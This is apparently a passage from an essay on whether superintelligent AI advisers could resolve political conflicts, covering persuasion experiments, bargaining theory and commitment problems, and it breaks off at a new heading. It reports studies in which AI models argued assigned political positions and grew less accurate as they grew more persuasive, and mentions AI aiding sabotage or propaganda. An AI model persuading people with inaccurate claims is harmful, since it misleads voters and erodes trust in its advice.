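In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped others from testing for COVID-19 while it developed its own test, which was faulty and late. Shulman's adviser would have told the White House to overrule the agency. It would also have recommended spending at least ten times as much on Operation Warp Speed, the Trump administration's program to mass-produce vaccines before trials had finished, and running challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine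 quickly. It would have looked for every delay, even the three days lost when a committee went home for the weekend before making a decision.

Shulman had the benefit of hindsight, but he says that even at the time, the people who best understood the details were most likely to think vaccines could come much faster than ever before.

### Advice that appeals to a leader's ambitions

Shulman's adviser usually appeals to a leader's self-interest. It argues for overruling the CDC by forecasting how the pandemic will hurt the president's chances of reelection, and when the president asks how to maximize those chances, it recommends challenge trials. It warns China's leaders that the outbreak could weaken their hold on power. Grok would tell even conservatives who distrust vaccines that refusing vaccination was killing conservatives disproportionately and losing their side votes.

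A far more intelligent adviser changes leaders' beliefs about what serves their interests, but not the interests. It works well in a pandemic because nearly everyone, including the president, wants the disease gone. On other issues, a policy that wins an election, such as a tax cut that the government will have to reverse a year later, may be bad for the country. If a leader asked the adviser how to win reelection, it would recommend the tax cut.

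Leaders also worry about blame. Suppose a health minister must decide whether to buy a vaccine before anyone knows if it works, and everyone who has studied it puts its chances at 60%. The minister would gain 2 points of popularity, in invented units, if it worked and lose 10 in the scandal if it failed. Buying it would therefore change the minister's popularity by an average of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.8 points. Waiting would leave it unchanged, because voters wouldn't know they had missed a vaccine that worked.

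Now suppose an adviser the whole country trusts publicly recommends buying the vaccine. If it fails, the minister loses only 2, having followed the best advice available, so buying is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = +0.4. If the minister waits and the vaccine works, the minister now loses 5, so waiting has an expected loss of 0.6 × 5 = 3. The minister therefore buys the vaccine. The advice changed the decision because voters heard it too, even though the minister learned nothing new from it. It would have less effect if each party's voters trusted a different adviser.

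Governments can also ignore good evidence when nobody seems to have much reason to oppose it. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, studied 30 American cities that had run 73 randomized trials of small changes to how they communicated with residents. The cities adopted the change they had tested in only 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence did little to predict which ones. Whether the trial had altered an existing message or introduced a new one mattered more. Cost doesn't seem to explain this, because the pattern was the same for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send. DellaVigna and colleagues think the main cause was inertia. They also found that both experts and practitioners had expected the evidence to matter more. An adviser that kept reminding officials of results they hadn't acted on might help a lot.

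### When the other party wants the plan to fail

Rob Wiblin, who hosted the interview, objected that politics is a contest for power. A vaccine before the 2020 election would have helped Trump, so the Democrats could have asked their own advisers how to slow it down. Neither man offered evidence that anyone tried this, but a superintelligent adviser would presumably be good at sabotage if the people it advised asked for it.

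Shulman replied that a party that deliberately made a pandemic worse would horrify the public and many activists and political leaders. Such a tactic works only if voters blame the wrong people. He mentioned accusations that Republicans in Congress had created gridlock under President Obama and then campaigned against it. Honest advisers could help voters assign blame correctly. They could tell a voter whose home had flooded how much of the damage came from the hurricane and how much from the government's poor response. They could also forecast which party would leave the voter better off in four years.

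Shulman thinks such advice would have an enormous effect even if only 5% of voters took it seriously and switched parties because of it. If the other 95% split evenly, the party this group backed would win 52.5% to 47.5%.

His reply is most convincing where nearly all voters agree on what counts as harm. If they want different things, some voters may favor the people who blocked a policy once they know who they are. In Fukuyama's city, for example, the water workers might vote for a party that stopped the new system.

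Shulman also worries that people may not want honest advice. People like news that flatters their side, though he notes that few would sign up for a service that promised to lie to them, and that even the Soviet Communist Party called its newspaper *Pravda* ("truth"). Someone certain of a religion or an ideology might notice that honest AI tends to weaken people's faith in it, and ask for an AI that protects that faith. Cheap AI labor could also produce polished propaganda for views that few experts would defend, such as that the Earth is only a few thousand years old.

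A dictatorship might go further and use AI to make its officials more loyal. Its future leaders could then be people taught this way to believe the party line, who would base their decisions on it. Still, Shulman's best guess is that AI will greatly improve public understanding and that people will largely come to agree on factual questions that have an answer.

### The benevolent despot

In the 1890s, the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell complained that his colleagues wrote as if they were advising a benevolent despot. The American economist James Buchanan took up the complaint and helped found public choice theory, which assumes that people in government pursue their own aims just as people in markets do. In a 1977 paper excerpted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017), Buchanan wrote that no benevolent despot exists and that governments consist of voters, legislators who act "for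 voters and for themselves", and bureaucrats who carry out policies, including some of their own. In a profile from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (2003), he named Wicksell's complaint as one reason he had always been an outsider among economists.

As Econlib, an economics website, explains, the phrase "benevolent despot" combines two assumptions. Treating the ruler as a despot ignores the political constraints on policy, and treating the ruler as benevolent assumes that policymakers want only to do good. Either assumption could be wrong while the other is right. A kind president may face a hostile legislature, and a dictator with unlimited power may be cruel.

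Shulman's adviser appeals to leaders' ambition and fear of blame, so he does not assume that they are benevolent. But he sometimes comes close to assuming that they are despots, as when he says that leaders who already hold power could behave very differently without convincing everyone else. In his view, Trump wanted a fast vaccine but didn't understand all the technology and couldn't find enough experts he trusted to push it through. Shulman thinks AI could supply as many as he needed.

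More staff would help when a leader's orders get lost or officials don't know how to carry them out, but they wouldn't give the leader legal authority to overrule a court, a legislature or a state governor. The court, legislature and governor would each have an adviser too, which might find good reasons for them to refuse. Buchanan's criticism therefore applies more to disputes in which several people want different things and can each block a policy than to Shulman's points about lost time and hidden information.

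### Does cleverness bring power?

Dwarkesh Patel (2026) doubts that an adviser would gain power of its own just by being intelligent enough. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, he describes a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains. The other person pointed out that this would make Trump the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel adds that it would also make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived, and concludes that he had defined power rather than intelligence.

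Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy encourage the confusion, because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning. In real life, power depends more on the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and lies in an unmarked grave. Yet Britain built an empire partly because it had many people like him. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that intelligence is only modestly related to a person's income but strongly related to how well a country does, because clever people's work benefits others. By analogy, superintelligent advisers could make a country much richer and better governed without having much power themselves.

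One reader of the essay objected that power may require charisma and an appetite for risk and still depend heavily on intelligence, and asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. In a long reply to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum, another reader argued that an AI could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and that thousands of copies could work together toward goals of their own. That is a reason to fear AI systems that act for themselves, but an adviser would still have to persuade someone.

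Patel's view is compatible with much of Shulman's, since the adviser in the COVID-19 example also relies on trust. An official can avoid blame by citing its recommendation only because others believe it. But that trust would have to come from the adviser's record and from audits, not from its intelligence.

### What people take their interests to be

Buchanan and Patel may make interests seem more fixed than they are. The economist Rodrik (2014) argues in *When Ideas Trump Interests* that people cannot act on an interest without ideas about what they are trying to achieve, how the world works, and what they could do. An adviser could change people's ideas about all three.

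People's aims depend partly on who they think they are. The same voter can be a member of the middle class, an evangelical Christian and a teacher, and may judge a policy differently depending on which of these matters most at the time. Rodrik cites the suggestion that French nobles in the 17th century may have cared as much about honor and glory as about money. If so, an adviser that knew only their incomes would have misjudged their aims.

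What voters and rulers believe about how the world works affects which policies they think will serve their aims. In the 1950s and 1960s, many governments in poor countries directed their economies closely, partly because they thought that people there responded little to prices. Policies began to move toward markets as research showed that the poor respond to prices as much as the rich do. Similarly, a greedy ruler who thinks people can't avoid taxes will set taxes as high as possible, but an equally greedy ruler who learns that people can hide their income or revolt will set them lower.

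New ideas about what is possible can also make a reform acceptable to people who would otherwise block it. In the 1970s, the Chinese state required farmers to sell it grain at low fixed prices, which gave the government revenue and city workers cheap food. Free prices would have made farming more efficient, but they would also have reduced that revenue and made food more expensive in the cities. China kept the compulsory sales and let farmers sell anything beyond them at market prices. The leadership had the same interests as before but found a reform that served them. In Japan after 1868, the ruling elite promoted industry in a way that strengthened the central government, and so avoided losing power to a new industrial class.

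Rodrik's historical examples don't prove that new ideas caused the changes. A ruling group might adopt an idea because its interests had already shifted. In *The Political Economy of Ideas*, Rodrik and Mukand (2018) propose a framework in which ideas and vested interests influence each other. Ideas can also be slow to change. Rodrik notes that after the 2008 financial crisis, few people changed their minds about whether banks were over- or underregulated, although everyone had seen the same crash.

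Powerful people can also use ideas to their advantage. Rodrik notes that interest groups in a democracy rarely argue for a policy by saying it would benefit them. Supporters of financial deregulation in the United States, for example, said it would help ordinary people, not Wall Street. He also imagines an elite that persuades everyone else to work harder in this life for a reward in the next. An adviser that can change what people believe their interests are could therefore mislead them as well as correct their mistakes.

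### How far can AI change people's opinions?

Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, has led several large experiments on whether AI can change people's political views. In the first, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which position to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers then compared their ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

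The most persuasive model tested, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, shifted people's views by almost 12 points. One month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

Larger models were more persuasive, but training a model with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points because of their later training. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average, while asking the model to use plenty of facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. But when Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims, they found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

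A second project compared AI with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reported on 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy positions they expected to argue best, and the other persuaders argued for the same ones. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

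| Persuader | Help and rewards | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | £10 bonus for the best tenth | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice and prizes of up to £1,000 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice and the same prizes | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | Eight paid hours of research and the same prizes | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, with a tool showing what the AI would have said | 9.7 |
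| AI | Instructions to use facts and evidence | About 13 |

The AI was more persuasive on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Of the people who had opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups, those who made more claims changed more minds.

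People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people who heard more of them were barely more likely to think the other side had lied. A superintelligent adviser might find better arguments than any debater, but in these experiments, making more claims was enough to win.

Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to change someone's politics for long. But people might consult an AI adviser every day, and no study has yet measured the effect of doing so for years.

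Voters' choice of candidate may be harder to change than their views on policy. In a separate experiment described in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025), an AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her after about six minutes.

### From opinions to actions

Opinions affect policy only if people act on them. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, April 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. AI models tried to get them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to another website, give their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organization behind the petition.

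A conversation with the AI raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about something else. In the first experiment, people also gave the organization behind the petition an average of 8 pence more from a small bonus.

The versions of the AI that changed the most opinions were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Giving people facts about the issue was one of the best strategies for changing their opinions but the worst of the eight for getting them to sign. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. With so few versions to compare, the experiments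 could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

The AI seems to have changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while its effect on signing was mainly among those who already had. An adviser could therefore increase political activity without bringing the two sides closer to agreement. If each side's AI mainly spurred its own supporters to act, disputes might intensify.

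AI also persuaded people to give more to charity. In the contest between humans and AI, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with a professional fundraiser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking with the AI raised it by 21 pence. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Signing a petition and giving away part of a small bonus are also much easier than going on strike or accepting a higher tax.

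### The researchers chose the direction

These experiments show that people are less stubborn than a committed conflict theorist might expect. But in each one, the researchers chose which way the AI would try to move people's opinions, so a change of opinion was not evidence that the new opinion was better.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, March 2026) reports two American experiments that compared AI models, with 19,145 participants in total. The issues were whether to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and whether to let illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. In the first experiment, chatbots arguing for the lower fees raised support by 20 percentage points on average, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. The comparison somewhat favors the chatbots, because the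 video lasted a minute at most.

In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues had the chatbots argue against whatever each participant already believed. The four models won over 17 to 26 of every 100 people who had opposed a policy, and 8 to 12 of every 100 who had supported it, beyond any change in a comparison group. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive overall, and xAI's Grok 4 the least. The same models could therefore argue successfully both for and against a higher minimum wage. They almost never objected to the task, and Claude refused only once, explaining both sides instead. The greater success with opponents may reflect who took part as much as the strength of the arguments. Chen and colleagues measured opinions only immediately after the conversation, so their results don't show how long the changes lasted.

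The two camps moved toward each other in that experiment only because each person got a chatbot that argued for the other side. If people had chosen their own, many would probably have picked one that agreed with them. A neutral adviser would follow the evidence without a conclusion to defend. To test one, researchers could have people who disagree about a policy consult the same honest AI, without telling it what to argue, and see whether they come to agree. None of the four studies of policy persuasion tried this.

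If people can use persuasive AI for whatever goal they choose, its effects depend heavily on who has access to it. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that rich companies, campaigns and governments could gain influence if they have the best systems. If such systems became cheap, small charities and local activists could compete with them on better terms. But equal access would not make the contest neutral, because AI developers could still decide which positions their models will argue for.

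## Could a smarter adviser find deals that everyone accepts?

If the people who gain from a policy pay the people who lose, a dispute can end even though the interests behind it stay opposed. In the water example, once the adviser had put the system's chance of working at 0.9, households expected to gain 85, workers to lose 22.5 and private sellers to lose 31.5. The households could pay the workers and sellers 54 in total to cover their losses and still keep 31. A slightly larger payment would give both groups a reason to want the pipes, although neither would care any more about clean water.

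A clever adviser could write a better contract. Suppose the households promise to pay the workers 25 and the sellers 35, but only if the system works. The households then keep 40 if it works and lose 50 if it fails, so their expected gain is still 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 50 = 31. Only the households now have to trust the adviser's forecast, because the workers and sellers are paid only if they lose, and the payment covers their loss exactly.

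### Coase's argument

The British economist Ronald Coase explained the general principle in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). Suppose the workers and sellers have a legal right to block the water system. The households can buy their consent for 54. Now suppose the households have a right to build it. The workers and sellers would have to offer the households more than 85 to stop, but stopping the system is worth only 54 to the workers and sellers. The system is built in both cases, and the law determines only who bears the loss of 54. The principle, which economists call the Coase theorem, is that if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will agree on the policy with the largest total gain, whoever holds the rights. Coase thought bargaining usually costs a good deal.

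Without the payment, the water system is only a potential Pareto improvement, because the winners could compensate the losers but don't have to. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939 that economists judge policies by this weaker test. But a worker who loses a job is still worse off if the households could have paid and didn't. An adviser who wants the workers' consent has to include the payment in the plan.

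A smarter adviser could also find cheaper ways to compensate people. If a job at the new treatment plant cost the households 10 to provide but was worth 22.5 to the workers, the bill would fall from 54 to 41.5. The Chinese grain reform that Rodrik describes likewise protected those who could have blocked it.

### When there is far more to share

Compensation is easier when the gains are larger. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, the engineer Eric Drexler (2018) imagined that AI would make the world's productive capacity a thousand times larger, soon enough for today's leaders to plan for it. A leader who tried to take everything would then gain little more than by sharing, and would risk a ruinous conflict. In Drexler's picture, billionaires would still be the richest and would build starships, but even the world's poorest people would have orbital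 spacecraft.

Suppose two parties each start with half of the world's resources. The table shows how much richer each share would make a party, measured in doublings of its current resources.

| Growth in total resources | Party takes half | Party takes 90% | Party is left with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | +0.6 | +1.4 | −1.7 |
| 1,000 times | +10.0 | +10.8 | +7.6 |

If total wealth grows by 50%, a party whose share falls from half to a tenth ends up much poorer than it is today. If total wealth grows a thousandfold, that party ends up about 200 times richer. But in both cases, taking 90% instead of half is worth about 0.8 of a doubling to the other party. If people value every doubling equally, as economists often assume, faster growth doesn't reduce the incentive to take the larger share.

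Drexler's later essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, concedes in a footnote that people don't value every doubling of income equally. Someone who lives on $100,000 a year would care much more about getting $200,000 than about whether a windfall came to $100 million or $200 million a year.

Abundance discourages fighting mainly when a fight could destroy the gains. Suppose a party values every doubling of what it has equally, and that if it tries to grab 90% of the total and fails, it ends up with only what it has today. With growth of 50%, the attempt is better for it than an even split if its chance of success is above 41%. With thousandfold growth, the chance has to be above 92%. But if a party that failed would still get a tenth of the larger total, the threshold would be 73% in both cases.

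Leaders would have to see all this in advance, and an adviser could help them do so. Drexler complains that the prospect of thousandfold growth is too strange for serious policy discussion. He thinks leaders who expected such growth would find a fight over resources in the South China Sea absurd.

### Losses that only the losers know

The households may not know how much the sellers stand to lose, and the sellers have a reason to exaggerate. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure fully solves this problem for one buyer and one seller who each know only what the item is worth to themselves. The proof assumes that either can walk away, that no outsider adds money, and that each thinks the item might be worth more to the seller than to the buyer. Under these conditions, some deals that would benefit both sides will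 fail.

In the water example, the item is the sellers' consent. Suppose the sellers' loss and the households' gain could each be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. If a deal went through whenever the gain was larger than the loss, the average net gain would be 1/6. The best possible procedure closes the deal only when the gain exceeds the loss by at least 1/4, which yields an average of 9/64, or about 84% of 1/6. It misses 44% of the worthwhile deals, though these are the ones with the smallest net gains.

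Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had already found a simple game that does this well. Each side names a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. Each side shades its price in its own favor. A seller with a loss of *v* asks for ⅔*v* + ¼, and a buyer with a gain of *v* offers ⅔*v* + 1/12. If the true loss is 0.4 and the true gain is 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48. They don't trade, although a price of 0.5 would have left both better off.

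A procedure that gets people to tell the truth must pay them about as much as they could get by lying. A seller who would lose little must receive almost as much as a seller with a large loss could demand, and the households need a similar reward for admitting how much they want the pipes. A deal that is only slightly worthwhile doesn't produce enough to pay for both. An outsider could make up the difference, but in this example the subsidy would be 1/6, as much as all the deals are worth.

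Who owns what at the start also matters, contrary to the Coase theorem. In an example from Ohio State University's lecture notes *Myerson and Satterthwaite, "Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading," JET 1983*, each side owns half of an item. Both report what the whole item is worth to them, and the side with the higher figure buys the other's half for a third of that figure. If the reports are 0.6 and 0.3, the first side pays 0.2 for a half worth 0.3 to it, and the second gives up a half worth only 0.15 to it. Neither side knows when it reports whether it will buy or sell, so the temptations to exaggerate and to understate cancel out. An adviser could suggest such an arrangement before a dispute began, such as joint ownership of the water route by the households and sellers.

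A superintelligent adviser might also infer the true losses. It could estimate the sellers' profits from their fuel purchases and the number of tankers on the road, then propose a payment that covered their losses. It would not need exact figures, because the theorem applies only if the ranges of possible gains and losses overlap. If the adviser could show that the households would gain at least 70 and that the others would lose at most 60 in total, a fixed payment of 65 would suit everyone, and nobody would have to reveal anything more. The large gains Drexler expects would make such gaps between gains and losses more common.

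However, the sellers would not want an adviser to reveal their true loss to the households. The households could then offer them 32, barely more than the 31.5 they expected to lose, and keep nearly all the surplus. Even with perfect knowledge, the groups would still have to agree on how to divide the surplus of 31. The workers and the sellers can each block the project, so each may hold out for most of it. If each group demands 50, the households would have to pay 100 for a project that gains them only 85, so they give up.

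Real negotiations usually cover several issues at once. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, gives the examples of international agreements and labor contracts, which set wages, benefits and working conditions together. Adding issues makes more trades possible, because each side can give way on what it cares about least, but also gives each side more preferences to hide.

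### Promises that nobody can enforce

A deal that everyone likes today can fail because nobody expects it to last. Suppose the households cannot pay 54 at once and promise to pay it over ten years. Once the pipes are running, the sellers will have lost their customers and much of their power to make trouble, and the next council may stop the payments. Sellers who foresee this will keep blocking the pipes. Even if the households could pay everything in advance, the sellers could take the money and demand more.

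Two companies in this position would sign a contract and rely on the courts to enforce it. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), Daron Acemoglu argued that this often fails in politics, because no outside body is strong enough to hold the people who control the state to their promises. Suppose a ruler's policies keep a country poor, and the citizens would gladly pay the ruler to change them. Both sides can see that a deal would benefit them and still fail to reach one. A ruler who kept power could return to the old policies after taking the money, and one who gave up power first would have no way to make the citizens keep paying.

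Acemoglu contrasted this explanation with the view that societies choose bad policies because their leaders hold mistaken beliefs. A superintelligent adviser would correct those beliefs, but the ruler in this example has made no mistake.

A well-designed deal can reduce the need for trust. The adviser could divide the city into ten districts and have the households pay the sellers a tenth of the money as the pipes reached each one. Neither side could then cheat the other out of much more than a tenth of the deal. But some concessions are hard to divide, such as command of the army, and a ruler who gives that up has little left to bargain with. A more intelligent adviser would also be better at noticing when one side could gain by breaking a promise, and the other side would know that.

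*The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory test of Acemoglu's idea. Groups reached better outcomes when the rules gave players more ways to commit themselves. This was true even when some players could commit more than others, and when players had to redistribute political power first. So people will commit themselves when they can, but an adviser who only recommends cannot create a court that governments must obey.

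The same problem affects Drexler's plan, since a country that led the world in AI could promise to share the gains and later keep them for itself. *How to Make the Future Better*, from the research group Forethought, suggests looking for ways the United States could credibly commit to sharing the benefits and respecting other countries' sovereignty. Other countries might then feel less need to race to build advanced AI themselves.

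### Not knowing who will lose

People may also oppose a good policy because they can't tell whether they will be among the winners. In an example from Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik's *Resistance to Reform* (1991), a reform will make 51 of 100 voters $5 richer and the other 49 voters $1 poorer. If everyone knew their own result, it would pass. But suppose 49 of the winners know they will gain, while the other 51 voters know only that two of them will gain and 49 will lose. Each of the 51 expects (2 × 5 − 49 × 1) / 51, a loss of about 76 cents. They vote against the reform and defeat it, although it would have benefited a majority and produced a net gain of $206.

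A promise to compensate the losers may not help, because the 51 winners could later vote to cancel it. If a government imposed the reform anyway, the majority would want to keep it. Fernandez and Rodrik pointed to trade reforms in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, which authoritarian governments introduced against the wishes of businesses that later defended the reforms.

Here intelligence alone could remove the obstacle, because an adviser that could identify the two hidden winners would turn a 51 to 49 defeat into a 51 to 49 victory. But the same knowledge could break up an agreement. Suppose another reform will give 40 voters $5 each and cost 60 voters $1 each, and nobody knows who is in which group. Each voter expects to gain $1.40 on average, so everyone votes for it. If the adviser publishes the names before the vote, the 60 losers will vote it down unless the winners compensate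 them. An adviser that wanted both reforms to pass would have to reveal who gains and who loses in the first case and withhold it in the second, which would be hard to reconcile with complete honesty.

### Rank, power and things people will not sell

Every deal so far depends on a surplus that the parties can share. Contests over rank may not have one. Suppose two leaders care only about how far ahead of each other they are, and *x* stands for what each one has:

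u_A = x_A − x_B

u_B = x_B − x_A

The two payoffs always add up to zero, whether the leaders have 100 between them or 100,000, so no deal can make both better off. Few people care only about how much more they have than someone else. If each leader subtracted only half of what the other had, a rise from 50 each to 50,000 each would lift both payoffs from 25 to 25,000. Drexler grants that concern for rank limits his argument, but thinks people might tolerate very unequal wealth if everyone lived well. He considers the desire for power over other people a harder problem.

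Some rivals for power can still make limited deals that benefit both sides. Only one party can hold the presidency at a time, but two parties whose advertisements cancel each other out would both save money by agreeing to run fewer. They could also take turns in office, provided the first to govern would actually step down.

Other disputes persist because at least one side thinks it wrong to accept any payment. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues studied this among Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007). They presented hypothetical peace deals that required giving up something many participants considered sacred, such as land or refugees' right to return. Among people who held these values absolutely, adding money or other material benefits to a deal did not reduce anger or support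 for violence. Anger and support for violence did fall when the deal also required the other side to give up something it considered sacred, even with no material benefit to the participants.

An adviser that considered only compensation would make some disputes worse. A wiser one might notice that the parties wanted an apology more than money and find wording that both could accept. But if two sacred claims are truly incompatible, there may be no such wording.

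### Do more intelligent people cooperate more?

If a superintelligent adviser helped people understand their long-term interests, they might cooperate without a formal deal. *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019) tested whether intelligence increases cooperation. The researchers gave students a reasoning test, put high and low scorers in separate sessions without telling them why, and had pairs play simple games for money. Across all versions of the experiment, 792 people took part.

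The main game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the players earned 48 points each if both cooperated and 25 each if neither did. A player who defected against a cooperator got 50 and left the other with 12. After every round there was a 75% chance of another round with the same partner, so a match lasted four rounds on average.

At first, both groups cooperated about equally often. By the end, high scorers cooperated 80% to 90% of the time and low scorers about 40%. Proto and colleagues attribute much of the difference to small lapses. After both players had cooperated in a round, low scorers were more likely to defect to gain two extra points, and they lost many more points later as trust broke down. When high and low scorers played in the same sessions, cooperation rose over time in both groups.

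Intelligence made much less difference in other games. In Stag Hunt, players do best when both choose the same risky action, and neither gains by abandoning it. Both groups soon learned to choose it. In Battle of the Sexes, two players must coordinate but prefer different outcomes, like a couple choosing between a play and a match. Both groups learned to take turns, the high scorers slightly faster. Neither game offers a quick gain for breaking a good arrangement, so players did not need higher intelligence to resist one.

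High scorers also cooperated little in the prisoner's dilemma when the chance of another round was only 50%, except in one unusual session. The payoffs may explain this. Against someone who cooperates until betrayed, steady cooperation earns 67 points more than steady defection in a match that lasts four rounds on average (192 versus 125). With a 50% chance of another round, a match lasts two rounds on average, and the advantage is only 21 points. Cooperating at first with someone who always defects loses 13 points in either match, so the risk is much more worthwhile in the longer one. Intelligence helped people pursue a shared long-term interest but did not make them generous.

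People can cooperate less when they know which of them is cleverer. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023) told some players roughly how their test scores compared with their partner's. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell because higher scorers trusted lower scorers less. In a Battle of the Sexes where the favored player got 48 and the other got 25, higher scorers tried to force their preferred outcome. They gave way more when the smaller payoff was only 12. Lambrecht and colleagues suspect the higher scorers expected their partners to resist such an unequal result. In a policy dispute, a side with a visibly better adviser might also try to force its preferred outcome.

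### When foresight does not bring restraint

Even people who understood the future perfectly might cause a disaster if others would bear most of the losses. Suppose several equally intelligent companies share a fishery, and one of them dominates it. By overfishing, the dominant company can earn an extra 20 before the stock collapses. The collapse will cost the companies 100 in total, but the dominant one will lose only 10 because it can send its ships elsewhere. It therefore gains 10 overall by causing a collapse that it foresees. If the company were more intelligent, it would still find no error in this plan, and it might find new ways to shift losses to others.

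The students in the prisoner's dilemma differed in that those who defected soon suffered the consequences themselves. The more a group can escape the long-term harm from its actions, the less reason we have to expect intelligence to restrain that group.

The fishery could still be saved. The other companies stand to lose 90, so they could pay the dominant one 15 to stop, and everyone would be better off. This is Coase's argument again, with the usual difficulty that the company might take the money and keep fishing, or demand another 15 next year. The companies would have done better to agree on a catch limit before any of them knew which would dominate. Each would then have had more to fear from a rival with no limit than from a limit on itself. Here, unlike in Fernandez and Rodrik's first example, not knowing who will win makes agreement easier.

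### Betting on who is right

When people want different things, a disagreement about the facts can make a deal possible. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2017) considered two parties, such as nations, that build a machine to act for both. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green.

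An even split gives Alice and Bob 20 each. Suppose they instead program the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the bet.

Critch proved that something similar holds for any policy that neither party could improve for itself without making the other worse off, judged by each party's own beliefs. The machine must evaluate each party's interests using that party's beliefs, and it must give more weight over time to the party that predicts better:

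weight on party j ∝ w_j × P_j(observations so far)

Here w_j is the weight the parties agreed on at the start, and P_j is the probability that party *j* assigned to what the machine has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice's wishes now count nine times as much as Bob's, so the robot gives her the whole cake.

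Governments could use the same idea without building such a machine. Suppose one party thinks a new tax will raise unemployment and the other disagrees. The two parties could pass the tax with a clause that repeals it if unemployment rises above a set level. Supporters expect the tax to stay and opponents expect it to be repealed, so both may accept the law without agreeing about its effects.

But the gain from such bets can be an illusion. Whatever color the robot sees, one person gets 30 and the other nothing, so together they get 30 instead of the 40 they would get by sharing. If an adviser convinced both that red and green were equally likely, each would expect only 15 from the bet, so they would split the cake instead. This is why Gilboa and colleagues distrusted trades that depend on incompatible beliefs. Critch assumes that each party already knows what the other thinks and still disagrees,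 so his result is most useful where no adviser has everyone's trust.

It also leaves much of the bargaining unresolved. Critch points out that a policy that served Alice and ignored Bob completely would satisfy his condition, since any change in Bob's favor would leave Alice worse off. The parties still have to choose the starting weights, and each may exaggerate how well it could do without a deal. A party whose forecasts kept failing would also lose more and more influence over things it cared about as much as ever, which would give it a strong reason to abandon the agreement.

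### AI agents that bargain for people

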